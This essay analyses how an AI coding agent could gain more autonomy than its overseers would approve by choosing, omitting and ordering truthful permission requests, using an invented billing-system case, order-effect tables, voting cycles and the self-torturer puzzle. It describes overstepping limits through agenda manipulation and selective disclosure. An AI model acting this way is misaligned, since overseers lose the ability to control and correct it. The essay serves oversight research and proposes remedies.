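# How an AI agent could order true, justified permission requests to gain more autonomy than its overseers would approve

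## The claim and the situation it describes

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and use websites. The people who deploy an agent usually limit what it may do alone, and it has to ask permission when a task goes past those limits. One worry is that an agent that never lies could still gain more freedom than these people would knowingly give it, by choosing which honest requests to make and when to make them.

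An agent's overseers are the people or body with authority to grant, refuse or withdraw its permissions. A permission request is a proposal by the agent that its overseers let it do something it is not yet permitted to do, or relax a safeguard on it. A grant is a request they have approved. Autonomy is the range of things the agent may do without a person approving them first.

Take an invented case. In January a software company puts a coding agent to work on its billing system. The agent runs in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine with no network access, and an engineer approves every change. Over six months it makes six requests:

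- January: to run the test suite without asking. The engineers have approved that command every time for three weeks.
- February: to download packages from a public registry. Builds keep failing for want of them.
- March: to read the logs of the live system. A billing bug shows up only there.
- April: to merge changes to documentation without review. These wait two days on average, and no reviewer has ever sent one back.
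- May: to deploy to the staging servers, the company's rehearsal copy of the live system. A staging run would have caught two recent faults before customers met them.
- June: to undo a failed release at night. An outage in May lasted three hours because the engineer on call slept through the alarm.

An engineer who checked the agent's reasons would find them all true. By July the agent can bring in outside code, read logs that contain customers' details, merge some of its own work, and change the live system while everyone is asleep. If the engineers had seen all six requests in one list, they might have agreed to only four. They might also have noticed facts that no request mentioned, for instance that they fixed the March bug within a week but the agent kept its access to the logs.

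### How agents ask

Requests like these are ordinary in 2026. In one of its several approval settings, OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists triggers for a request, such as a network connection that the sandbox blocks, an edit outside the permitted folders, or a visit to a new website. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long had a similar default of asking before it ran commands or changed files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic points out that the software around the model, rather than the model itself, enforces the permission rules. An agent's arguments can therefore loosen a rule only by persuading somebody to change it.

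Most approvals cover a single action, but the ones that matter here are standing grants, which usually take the form of a line in a settings file. Deployed agents already help write those lines. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, when Codex asks to run a command outside the sandbox, it may also propose a rule for every command that begins the same way. If the user accepts, later runs skip the prompt. OpenAI tells users to review the suggested rule carefully. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's /fewer-permission-prompts command scans past sessions for common read-only operations and adds a prioritised list of them to the project's allowed actions. Both features are conveniences, and a user has to start the second one, but in both the agent picks the rule that is shown to the user or added to the file.

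Permission requests increasingly go first to another piece of software. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI lets a separate Codex agent approve or deny requests in the user's place. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated classifier would replace most permission prompts on several of its plans from August. The overseers are still the people who chose the reviewer and set its policy, though they no longer see each request.

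### The nearest unblocked strategy

An older idea in AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, gives a reason to expect trouble even from an agent that doesn't lie. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the idea. When designers penalize the option that scores best by a system's own criterion, the new best option is likely to be the most similar one that escapes the penalty.

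Arbital's example is a system whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it finds that giving people heroin scores well. When the programmers penalise heroin, it switches to cocaine, and when they penalise the known drugs, it plans research on a new one. When they penalise giving people drugs by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily. In symbols, preferences U1 have their optimum at X1. The programmers add a penalty P1, giving new preferences U2 = U1 + P1, and the system behaves well for a while. Then its range of options widens, and the optimum of U2 turns out to be X2, which differs from X1 only about enough to avoid P1.

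This can happen only under three conditions. First, the system must search for whatever serves its goal, so that when one option is closed it tries a similar one. Second, the domain must have too many options for anyone to list the similar ones. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the designers must lack an exact statement of what they value. The makers of a chess program have one, since they can say precisely what a win is.

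Suppose the agent's goal is wider autonomy, and it is forbidden to lie about why it needs a permission. Any sizeable codebase supplies many true reasons for relaxing some restriction, and the ban doesn't govern which of them the agent mentions, omits, or puts first. The engineers also have no written account of which combinations of permissions they would accept. If the agent is searching for ways to gain autonomy, choosing and ordering true requests looks like the closest route still open. Arbital compares this to an economic actor who, after the law forbids a profitable practice, switches to a similar one that barely complies with the letter of the law.

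A commenter on the entry agreed with the reasoning but drew a different lesson. The commenter thought nobody sensible would build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because that design looks hopeless for many reasons. On this view, the pattern counts against the design, and people working on a better one need not worry about it. I think this reply deserves to be taken seriously.

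Arbital's pattern fits well for an agent that wants autonomy and is honest only because a separate rule requires it. It doesn't fit an agent that wants its overseers to understand their situation, because that agent would consider a misleading selection of truths as bad as a lie. Which kind of agent current training produces is an empirical question.

### The argument

Stated in full, the argument has five premises:

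1. The agent values wider autonomy, either for its own sake or because it helps with something else the agent is pursuing.
2. The agent says only true things to its overseers.
3. There are more sound-looking requests than the overseers would want to grant together.
4. The agent influences which requests the overseers see, and when.
5. The overseers judge one request at a time and seldom reopen old grants.

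Conclusion: the total of the agent's grants can exceed what its overseers would approve.

The conclusion is only that an agent can gain more autonomy than its overseers would approve, not that it will. Premise 2, that the agent is honest, isn't needed to reach this conclusion, since a lying agent would gain the autonomy more easily. It is included because it makes the usual remedy ineffective, as overseers who check every statement for truth will find nothing wrong.

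Valuing autonomy isn't strictly needed either, since a total can grow too large by accident. But if the agent does value autonomy, as premise 1 says, its requests will tend to push the total upward. The premise is weaker than it may seem, because an agent that only wants to finish its work has some reason to want fewer interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues make this point about Codex, noting that training the main agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. They also warn that a model hiding its intent may produce a request that looks benign. The billing case is harder still, because each request really is benign when an engineer looks at it on its own.

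The claim depends heavily on premise 3. If the engineers would willingly grant all six requests as a package, the agent gains nothing by arranging them. Premise 4 matters only when there are alternatives to choose between. The agent can influence the outcome by choosing which requests to raise or by producing an order effect, which is a difference in the final set of grants caused only by the order of the requests.

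There is some direct evidence for premise 5. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later, and two of those only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better, although they found no setting in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, for revoking a session's access to a folder. Nearly all the proposals were designed to guard against agents that make mistakes or are misled by hostile text, not agents with purposes of their own.

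But premise 5 describes a habit that overseers can change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent should keep its authority only while current evidence, operating conditions and the organisation's tolerance for risk justify it. The paper notes that authority can become inappropriate even when the agent has not changed. This happened with the log access in the billing case, and a company that followed the proposal would have withdrawn that access in March.

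*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, already raises a version of this worry. It treats autonomy as something developers choose, separately from how capable the agent is. For agents whose user acts mainly as an approver, it lists as an open question how a misaligned agent might gradually persuade disengaged users to approve risky actions. The five premises describe a case that is harder in one respect, because the overseers may be paying full attention and each request may be a good one.

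### What "justified" and "would approve" mean

Both of these expressions have two readings, and people who disagree about the argument may only be reading them differently.

Overseers can judge whether a request is justified by an isolated test, which ignores earlier grants, or by an in-context test, which considers what the request adds to everything they have already granted. The March request easily passes the isolated test, because an agent with no network access could read the logs but not send them anywhere. By March, however, the agent has had an outside connection for a month, so under the in-context test the engineers might well insist on a copy of the logs without customers' names.

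"Would approve" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the overseers would judge the total of all grants better than the situation before the first one (the starting-point comparison), or that they would choose that total if they saw every possible request at once (the full-menu comparison). If the company sincerely prefers July, with its working builds and shorter outages, to January, the total passes the starting-point comparison. It still fails the full-menu comparison if the engineers, looking at all six requests and the alternatives nobody raised, would have picked only four of the six.

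The conclusion above uses the full-menu comparison, which makes it easier to establish but also less alarming, because almost anything people put together one decision at a time, such as the furniture in most houses, will differ from what they would have picked from a complete list. Failing this comparison is serious when the extra permissions are dangerous. It is worse if the total also fails the starting-point comparison, meaning that overseers who approved every item would rather have approved none.

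### What the claim is not

Whether the coding agent is deceiving the engineers depends on how deception is defined. Anthropic, in its published account of the character it wants its Claude models to have, describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. On a narrow reading, the agent deceives nobody, since the engineers believe nothing false about any of the six requests. It practises selective disclosure, saying only true things but choosing which ones to say. But Anthropic also rules out false impressions created by technically true statements or selective emphasis, and asks Claude to avoid actions its overseers "would prohibit if asked". An agent that met this standard would not order its requests to gain more autonomy than its overseers would approve.

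The standard leaves some room for doubt, because it pairs a strong duty not to deceive with only a weak duty to volunteer information. If the engineers assume that the six requests simply arose from the work, and the agent knows otherwise but doesn't correct them, that is deception by Anthropic's definition. If they have no view on how the requests came about, it is harder to say whether the agent is deceiving them.

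The claim also differs from the case where an agent cuts one large request into pieces. Those pieces share a single aim, which an overseer can see by putting them back together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an incident of roughly this kind, in which a model got round a control by steps that could each look acceptable, although the sequence led to something its users would not have approved. OpenAI responded by monitoring whole sequences of actions and asking what outcome they were working toward. The answer is less obvious in the billing case, because downloading packages has little to do with undoing a release at night, and each permission is useful without the other. The six permissions have in common only that the agent needs a human less often after each one.

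Permissions also accumulate without anyone planning it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Tired users made these rules without any scheming by an agent. The resulting total may be just as excessive as a planned one, and a review of the total would catch either. Anthropic's fix is that Claude Code's auto mode sets aside any allow-rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, regardless of where the rule came from. But when overseers refuse a request, an agent that values autonomy has a reason to look for another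 true case for more permissions, whereas unplanned accumulation involves no such motive.

Trust that grows with a track record is the hardest of these to distinguish from the situation the claim describes, because in both an outsider sees an agent receive more permissions over several months, each for a good reason. Anthropic says it expects to extend Claude's autonomy as research and infrastructure make it possible to trust the model's judgement. Users do something similar. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often when something seemed off. They were still supervising the agent, but by watching for problems instead of approving each step.

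So the benchmark is what the overseers would approve in July, after six months of experience and with the whole list in front of them. They knew less in January, and an agent that has earned wider permissions since then will exceed what they would have approved at that time without anything having gone wrong. If the engineers review the whole list in July and keep all six grants, the agent has no more autonomy than they want it to have, whatever its reasons for asking.

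## Whether correct approvals can add up to a wrong total

A sceptic can answer this argument with simple addition. Suppose the engineers have some overall measure of how well off the company is with a given set of grants. Call it V(S), where S is the set. V goes up with saved hours and shorter outages and down with risk. The agent starts with the set S₀, and as the engineers grant its requests one by one the set becomes S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ. A request passes the in-context test if it raises V given everything already granted, so the gain from request number i is V(Sᵢ) − V(Sᵢ₋₁). Now add up all the gains:

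[V(S₁) − V(S₀)] + [V(S₂) − V(S₁)] + … + [V(Sₙ) − V(Sₙ₋₁)] = V(Sₙ) − V(S₀)

The value of every set in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, leaving only the value at the end minus the value at the start. If every gain on the left is positive, the difference on the right is positive too. Six requests that each pass the in-context test must therefore leave the company better off in July than in January, regardless of who chose them or why.

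This objection is powerful because it holds for any number of requests, whatever the agent's motives. Conversely, if the situation is worse in July than in January, at least one of the six approvals was a mistake when it was made, even if nobody can tell which.

So good approvals can produce a total that is worse than granting nothing only if one of the assumptions behind the sum is false. The first three are that the engineers compare each request with what they have already granted, that they decide by V and not by a separate rule, and that V exists, meaning that they can rank sets of grants consistently. The fourth is that they estimate V correctly, which an agent could prevent by choosing their evidence.

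Finally, it assumes that V itself stays the same, which isn't true in the billing case. After the engineers fixed the March bug, the agent's access to the live logs was only a risk, so V fell without any request. The sum counts only changes caused by requests, and a company can lose more between requests than it gains from them. Regular reviews of old grants would deal with this, but the other assumptions can fail even with such reviews.

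### Requests judged in isolation

The agent might ask for three permissions: to merge its own code without review, to change the monitoring settings, and to use production credentials, which give access to the live system. If each has a benefit of 3 and a risk of 1, each is worth +2 alone.

These permissions are much worse together. If the agent merges a faulty change or misuses production credentials, monitoring will normally raise an alarm, but it may not if the agent has also changed the monitoring settings. Unreviewed code is also more dangerous when the agent that wrote it can run it on the live system. Suppose each pair of these permissions, when held together, adds a cost of 3.

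| Permissions held | Separate values added up | Cost of the pairs | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Any two | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 6 | 9 | −3 |

An engineer who uses the isolated test approves all three requests and expects a total of +6. The actual total is −3, which is worse for the company than refusing all three. An engineer using the in-context test would have refused the second request, because it adds 2 on its own but forms a pair with the first that subtracts 3, for a net change of −1. Since the three permissions have the same numbers, the order of the agent's requests doesn't affect these results.

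In this example the claim holds in its most worrying form. The agent tells the truth, each request merits approval when an engineer considers it alone, and the total still fails even the starting-point comparison. But this happens only because the engineers ignore the permissions they have already granted, which they could start considering immediately.

How easily they could stop depends on how many grants there are. Three permissions make 3 pairs, six make 15, and twenty make 190, so even small interactions can matter a great deal. If each pair subtracted only a quarter of a point instead of 3, granting the tenth permission would still lower the total, and granting the eighteenth would bring it below zero. To apply the in-context test properly to a twentieth request, an engineer would have to consider 19 new pairs, as well as any trouble that arises only when the agent holds three or more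 permissions at once. An engineer with a queue of requests will be tempted to check only the one on the screen. It would help to show next to each request a list of current grants and the question of what the agent could do with the new permission that it couldn't do before.

### Many small risks under one ceiling

A company might also have two sensible rules that conflict. Suppose the engineers approve any useful request that carries less than a 1% risk of a serious incident, and suppose the company also wants the total risk from all grants to stay below 10%. The agent makes twenty requests, each with an independent risk of 0.9%. The chance of at least one incident from n grants is

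1 − (1 − 0.009)ⁿ

which is about 9.5% for eleven grants, 10.3% for twelve and 16.5% for twenty. All twenty requests pass the first rule, yet the total breaks the ceiling at the twelfth. Order plays no part in this, because the product is the same whichever request comes first. The agent doesn't need to be clever either, since it only has to keep finding useful things to ask for.

A total risk of 16.5% is not necessarily too high. Suppose a serious incident would cost the company 1,000 units and each permission brings a benefit of 10. A risk of 0.9% has an expected cost of 9, so each request is worth granting. All twenty together bring a benefit of 200 against an expected cost of about 165, so the company ends up better off than when it started, as it must if each approval is an improvement. If it cared only about expected value, it would have no reason to stop at eleven, and its mistake would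 be setting the ceiling there.

Some philosophers think this account is incomplete. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each choice to smoke is then exactly like the last, so if the smoker's preferences stay the same, standard theories of rational choice seem to permit only smoking every cigarette or smoking none. Tenenbaum and Raffman think this is plainly wrong, because a person who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems perfectly rational. They say the same of a parent who skips the child's car seat for one short trip but wouldn't make a habit of it. In their view, the smoker accepts each small risk but not the large risk that results, and no ranking of single choices captures both attitudes.

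A company might want a ceiling however that dispute is settled, because its engineers can't really tell a risk of 0.9% from one of 1.5%. At 1.5% each, the twenty grants would carry a total risk of about 26%. A ceiling limits the damage if the engineers' estimates are too low, but it works only if somebody keeps count. The company could treat it as a budget, so that each grant uses up part of the 10% and a twelfth request has to wait until the engineers withdraw an earlier grant.

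The assumption of independence is also doubtful when a single agent holds all the permissions. If all twenty risks depended only on whether the agent is untrustworthy, the chance of any incident might be no higher than 0.9%. But a single incident could then involve all twenty permissions and do much more damage.

### The self-torturer

The sum can't be computed if V doesn't exist. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Jay, who is choosing between three jobs. Job A is very stimulating and badly paid, job B is somewhat stimulating and decently paid, and job C is dull and very well paid. Jay prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the difference in pay is too small to make him give up the more interesting job. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large. Philosophers call such preferences intransitive.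 No assignment of numbers can represent them, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Someone with preferences like these can lose money by making trades that each look like an improvement. The encyclopedia describes Alex, who has a type C computer and $100. Alex prefers type B to type C, type A to type B, and type C to type A, and will pay a dollar each time to trade for a preferred type. After three trades, Alex has a type C computer again and $97. Many philosophers conclude that intransitive preferences are irrational.

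*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) is the best-known challenge to that conclusion. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try out the settings, and then he must either stay where he was or move up by one and receive $10,000. He may never go back down. Every week he seems to have good reason to move up, since he will feel no worse and will be $10,000 richer. But if he keeps going, he will end up in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

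If the self-torturer's preferences are reasonable, a series of individually reasonable choices can lead to a terrible outcome, and no arithmetic about V can rule that out. Quinn thought the preferences were reasonable and that the theory of rational choice needed to change.

Sceptics reply that if setting 1,000 is worse than setting 0, some step along the way must have made things worse. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, were early critics of Quinn along these lines, and Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, develop the argument. They imagine that the person, whom they call Alice, records how each setting feels. If setting 0 were painless and every setting felt exactly like the one before, setting 1,000 would be painless too, which contradicts the story. So her record must change somewhere.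 For instance, Alice might report slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% of the time at setting 11. She would then be weighing an extra $10,000 against an extra percentage point of discomfort, and there is no reason to expect her to prefer the money every time.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, works through a version with exact numbers. The money is worth 5 units per setting, and the pain subtracts about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. The money grows faster at first, so the net value rises, reaching a peak of about 32 units at setting 10. It then falls until almost all the gain has gone by setting 15, and at 16 the person is worse off than at the start. In real life nobody could say exactly where the peak is. Elson compares this to the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to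 turn a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does. The claim that one more step is always an improvement is false, and it looks true only because the point where it fails is blurred.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, gives the same reply and compares it with how economists think about pollution. A little pollution may be worth what a society gets in return, but a lot isn't, so there must be a best amount in between.

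But the reply implies that someone who starts exactly at the best setting should refuse a single offer of $10,000 to move up by one, even with no further offers to follow. Tenenbaum and Raffman find that hard to believe, and so might anyone who imagines turning down that much money to avoid a difference they can barely feel. They also argue that the puzzle doesn't need imperceptible steps, because most people would accept a slight increase in pain for a large enough sum. They add that the person might be ruined before reaching any step that was a bad bargain. That could happen only if no single V underlies both the person's judgement of the steps and their judgement of the total, and the two sides disagree about whether one does.

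Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that people have many aims with no exact point of success or failure, such as writing a good book or living fairly free of pain. No single hour away from the desk prevents a writer from finishing a book, but a writer who takes every such hour off won't finish. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. The self-torturer must stop somewhere acceptable, and because he aims to avoid serious pain, he can rationally turn down an offer that would be worth taking on its own.

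The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks the self-torturer should decide in advance where to stop and then keep to it, because he can expect to regret doing otherwise. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) describes three approaches to the puzzle, one of which asks when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that someone who planned to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 has more money, feels much the same, and has done nothing irrational.

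Chrisoula Andreou, whose book *Choosing Well* is the subject of Budolfson's paper, accepts that one may always prefer the next setting. But she adds that one must avoid ending up with an option from a bad category, such as "terrible", when one from a good category is available. Portmore likewise argues in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that even if advancing always served the man's preferences best, it wouldn't always be what he ought to do.

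Nearly everyone in this debate therefore agrees that the self-torturer should stop before the end, but they disagree about why. The practical lesson for an overseer is much the same either way, which is that a good reason to grant the next request on its own doesn't settle whether to grant it as part of a series.

### Whether overseers could be in this position

Engineers are in most respects better placed than the self-torturer, because they can withdraw a grant and he can never turn the dial down. They also deal with perhaps six or twenty permissions of different kinds, not a thousand nearly identical steps, and a change like giving an agent production credentials is easy to notice. A committee is more vulnerable to the puzzle, since majority votes can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A even when each member's preferences are consistent. Still, a strict version of Quinn's puzzle seems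 unlikely to arise in a company like the one in the billing case.

A milder version seems quite likely. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that people who always take the next step are using a common shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein had described. People comparing two options that differ in two respects first check whether one option is better in both. If neither is, they look for a respect in which the options are similar, ignore it, and decide by the other. They weigh the two respects against each other only if this fails.

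The permission requested in April removes a two-day wait for changes to documentation, and the engineers can see that benefit clearly. It also raises the risk to the company, but so slightly that they ignore the difference. They do the same in May and June, so they never weigh the total risk against the benefits. When they finally compare July with January, the difference in risk is too large to ignore, and they may find that they prefer the January arrangement.

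Tversky produced such loops in experiments by giving people a chain of options in which the most important feature changed only slightly from one to the next. When he told his subjects what they had done, they typically thought they had made a mistake. That suggests the engineers would also see their choices as an error to correct. If so, they do have something like V but failed to consult it.

Voorhoeve and Binmore's remedy is to compare each option with a distant baseline instead of with its neighbour. Alice would ask how much money she would need at setting 0 to be as well off as at setting 11, then ask the same about setting 749. She would take the settings in an order that keeps similar ones apart, so that she couldn't use the shortcut. In their illustration, she would need $60,000 to be as well off as at setting 11, but would pay up to $50,000 to avoid setting 749. She would then pick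 the setting with the highest figure.

Engineers could do this by comparing each proposed set of grants with January, but they could approve too much if they asked only whether the new set was still better. In Elson's numbers, every setting from 11 to 15 is better than setting 0, even though every step from 10 to 15 is a loss. The baseline is more useful for putting a value on each set, so that the engineers can look for the best one.

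Another variant of the self-torturer case may resemble a real company more closely. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac who faces the same offers but forgets each one afterwards, doesn't expect any more, and believes that his pain comes from an accidental injury. He seems rational at every step, even though he ends up in agony. A company where a different engineer answers each request is in much the same position, and none of the six engineers has done anything foolish. But this doesn't excuse the company, because it has a settings file that lists every grant, while the amnesiac has no such record.

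The company could plan ahead by deciding in January the most autonomy it would grant by July. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that there is nothing wrong with stopping one step late. Their objection has less force here, because the agent can choose what to propose next, whereas the self-torturer's offers follow a fixed schedule. Budolfson objects instead that the self-torturer knows least at the outset, since nobody at setting 0 can tell what it is like to live with both the pain and the money. He advises continuing until one can tell that one has passed the best point, and then stopping.

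That advice is sensible for permissions that have visible effects and that the engineers can easily revoke. If merging documentation without review goes badly, they will notice errors in the manual and restore the review. The advice is much worse for production credentials, where the first clear sign that the engineers have granted too much might be an incident. For those permissions, a limit set in advance seems better, even if it turns out somewhat too strict.

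### Better than the start, but not the best

Sound approvals can also fail to make a sound total for more ordinary reasons. In what philosophers call the preface paradox, the author of a long book has good grounds for every statement in it but writes in the preface that some are surely wrong, and both attitudes seem reasonable. Similarly, suppose the engineers have a 95% chance of being right about each of twenty approvals, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all twenty are right is only about 36%, so the engineers can stand by each approval and still expect to find a mistake among them. One bad approval in twenty may do little harm, so the total isn't necessarily bad, but the engineers still need to review all the approvals together, even if they are confident in each one.

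The economist Alfred Kahn made a related point about markets that comes closer to the problem overseers face. In *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), Kahn supposed that a hundred consumers each choose option x, and that the market responds with a large change X, equal to a hundred times x. The same consumers might not have voted for X if asked. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which shoppers decide.

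Unlike overseers, Kahn's consumers aren't individually responsible for the combined result of their choices. But his question, whether people would have chosen the outcome if somebody had offered it to them as a whole, is very close to the full-menu comparison. The sum at the start of this discussion doesn't settle that question, because it proves only that V(Sₙ) is higher than V(S₀) and doesn't limit how far V(Sₙ) may fall below the value of the best set the engineers could have had.

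In the March request, for example, suppose that full access to the live logs has a benefit of 5 and a risk of 2, for a net value of +3. A copy of the logs without customers' names would have been just as useful for finding the bug, with a risk of only 1, so its net value would have been +4. The agent asks only for full access. The engineers compare that with refusing, see a gain of 3 even after taking every earlier grant into account, and correctly approve it. If they had also been shown the copy as an option, they would have chosen it.

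The in-context test can't catch this because it compares a request only with refusal, not with alternatives that nobody raised. The order of requests can cause the same kind of shortfall, when an early grant that passes the test makes a better one fail later. So the summation objection shows that careful overseers with a consistent and accurate V can't approve their way to something worse than they began with, but they could still end up giving the agent more autonomy than they would have chosen. In the logs example the difference is only one point, but an agent that wants wider access has no reason to mention the version without the names.

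## How the order of requests can change the outcome

Suppose the billing agent asks for two permissions that overlap. Permission A would let it deploy low-risk changes without review. Permission B would let it deploy any change that passes the company's automated tests. If V again measures how well off the company is with a given set of grants, the engineers' values might be:

| Permissions held | V |
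|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A alone | 2 |
| B alone | 3 |
| A and B | 2.5 |

B alone is worth more than both together because A adds almost nothing useful once the agent has B. Most low-risk changes pass the tests, so an agent with B can already deploy them. A adds only the changes that look low-risk but either fail the tests or aren't covered by any, and the engineers would rather see those first.

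If the agent asks for A first, the engineers compare 2 with 0 and grant it. When it then asks for B, they compare 2.5 with 2 and grant that too. If the agent asks for B first, they compare 3 with 0 and grant it, but then they refuse A because it would bring the company down from 3 to 2.5. The agent ends up with both permissions in the first case and only B in the second, even though the engineers have the same values and information in both cases and every decision passes the in-context test.

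The total still passes the starting-point comparison, as the summation objection requires, because 2.5 is more than 0. But it fails the full-menu comparison, because engineers who saw all four rows of the table would choose B alone.

A surplus permission can remain in place like this whenever the pair's value lies between the values of A and B. If A and B together were worth 4, the engineers would grant both in either order. If together they were worth 1, the engineers would grant whichever came first and refuse the other, so a company that heard about A first would get a value of 2 when it could have had 3.

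An agent may ask for A before B without scheming. A company that is unsure of an agent usually starts it on low-risk work and widens its permissions if that goes well. This is sensible, but it means A is already in the settings file when B is added. An engineer who finds both there can infer very little about the agent's motives.

### What planning adds

Now suppose there are ten pairs like this one, and the value of each pair doesn't depend on the others. Ideally, the engineers would grant only the ten broad permissions, for a total value of 30. If the requests arrive in random order, then on average the narrow permission comes first in five pairs, so the agent gets five surplus permissions and the total value is 27.5. An agent that plans ahead asks for the narrow permission first in every pair, so it gets all ten surplus permissions and the total value is 25.

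Planning therefore doubles the surplus, but half of that surplus would have arisen without planning. The company is still 25 better off than when it started. In any pair of this kind, the loss must be smaller than V(B) − V(A), which is 1 here, because the engineers would refuse B if A and B together were worth less than A alone.

A random order would produce all ten surplus permissions once in 1,024 times, and eight or more about 5% of the time. An auditor who found all ten could largely rule out chance, but not the ordinary habit of starting with small requests, which gives the same result.

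For each pair, the planner needs to know, without exact numbers, that the engineers would grant the narrow permission by itself, would still grant the broad one afterwards, and would refuse the narrow one if the broad one came first. A wrong guess can lose the agent the broad permission. If the engineers actually valued A and B together at 1.8, they would grant A and then refuse B, which they would have granted if the agent had asked for it first.

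Independent pairs are also unusually easy to plan for, because the agent faces only ten yes-or-no choices. If all twenty permissions affected each other, there would be more than a million possible sets of granted permissions. The agent might need to know how the engineers would value many of those sets, which the engineers probably don't know themselves.

### Reopening old grants

Once the agent holds both A and B, the engineers can withdraw A and gain 0.5. The surplus therefore lasts only if nobody reconsiders A, or if the work of withdrawing it outweighs that gain. Somebody has to find the rule, check which scripts rely on it, and deal with whatever stops working. (Some grants also make later withdrawal harder by shifting power away from the overseers, which is a different problem.) If this work amounts to a loss of 0.6 for each of the ten narrow permissions, the engineers are right to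 leave them all in place, though they will wish they had heard the requests in another order.

In the simplest review, engineers check whether the company would be better off without each existing grant. In the original example, they would find that it is better off without A. This review fails when A and B together are worth only 1, because a company that has granted A loses by adding B or by dropping A, and gains only by replacing A with B. So when a request for B arrives, the engineers should compare granting A alone, B alone, and both.

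A more thorough remedy would remove the order effect. The engineers keep a list of every request so far, including the ones they refused, and choose the best combination from the whole list each time a new request arrives. The final list contains the same requests whatever order they came in, so the best combination is also the same (unless two combinations tie). Refused requests have to stay on the list because a permission that wasn't worth granting in March may become worth granting after a change in June.

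Six requests can be granted or denied in 64 combinations, which an engineer could check in an afternoon. Twenty requests have more than a million combinations, but engineers can check fewer by grouping the requests that affect each other. If the twenty requests form ten such pairs, each pair has four combinations, so there are only forty to check. This method doesn't cover permissions that nobody requested, because they aren't on the list.

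The engineers could also deal with the problem in advance by granting A on the condition that it lapses when they grant B. An expiry date is a cruder solution, and it works only if people let the permission expire. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the US Congress, which passed tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 that were due to end in 2010. Senator Dianne Feinstein called the end date "critical to my decision to support this legislation", because it would let Congress review the cuts. But in December 2010, Congress extended them to 2012.

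### When several overseers vote

So far the engineers have acted as one person with one set of values. Suppose the company instead gives the decision to a committee of three, which votes by majority on each request. The agent proposes three packages, each of which contains the one before it. (The letters have nothing to do with permissions A and B.)

- Package 0: the agent deploys nothing by itself.
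- Package a: it may deploy to the staging servers.
- Package b: it may also deploy to the live system during working hours.
- Package z: it may also deploy to the live system, and undo releases, at any hour.

The overseers rank the packages as follows. Ali and colleagues use the same pattern of rankings, with different labels, for an imaginary legislature.

| Overseer | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
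|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations lead | a | 0 | z | b |
| Product lead | b | a | 0 | z |
| Security lead | 0 | z | b | a |

Each ranking makes some sense. The operations lead wants the agent limited to staging, but thinks that an agent with access to the live system should be able to undo its mistakes at any hour. The product lead wants live deployments while people are around to watch them, and would prefer no autonomy to autonomy at night. The security lead would also prefer none, but thinks that if the agent must have some, partial autonomy is worst because nobody is clearly responsible for the result.

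The agent first proposes a, which passes by two votes to one because the operations and product leads prefer it to 0. It then proposes b, which the product and security leads prefer to a. Finally, it proposes z, which the operations and security leads prefer to b. The committee has moved from 0 to z by three honest majority votes, although all three overseers prefer 0 to z.

This is much worse than the example with A and B, because every overseer would prefer even the starting point to the combined permissions. The summation objection doesn't rule this out, because each overseer has a consistent ranking but the committee doesn't, so there is no single V to add up.

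A single vote between z and 0 would undo the whole sequence by three votes to none. An agent that knew the company always held this vote at the end would have no reason to go beyond a, because a is the only package that a majority prefers to 0. The cycle can do harm only if the committee compares each request with the current package and never with the original one.

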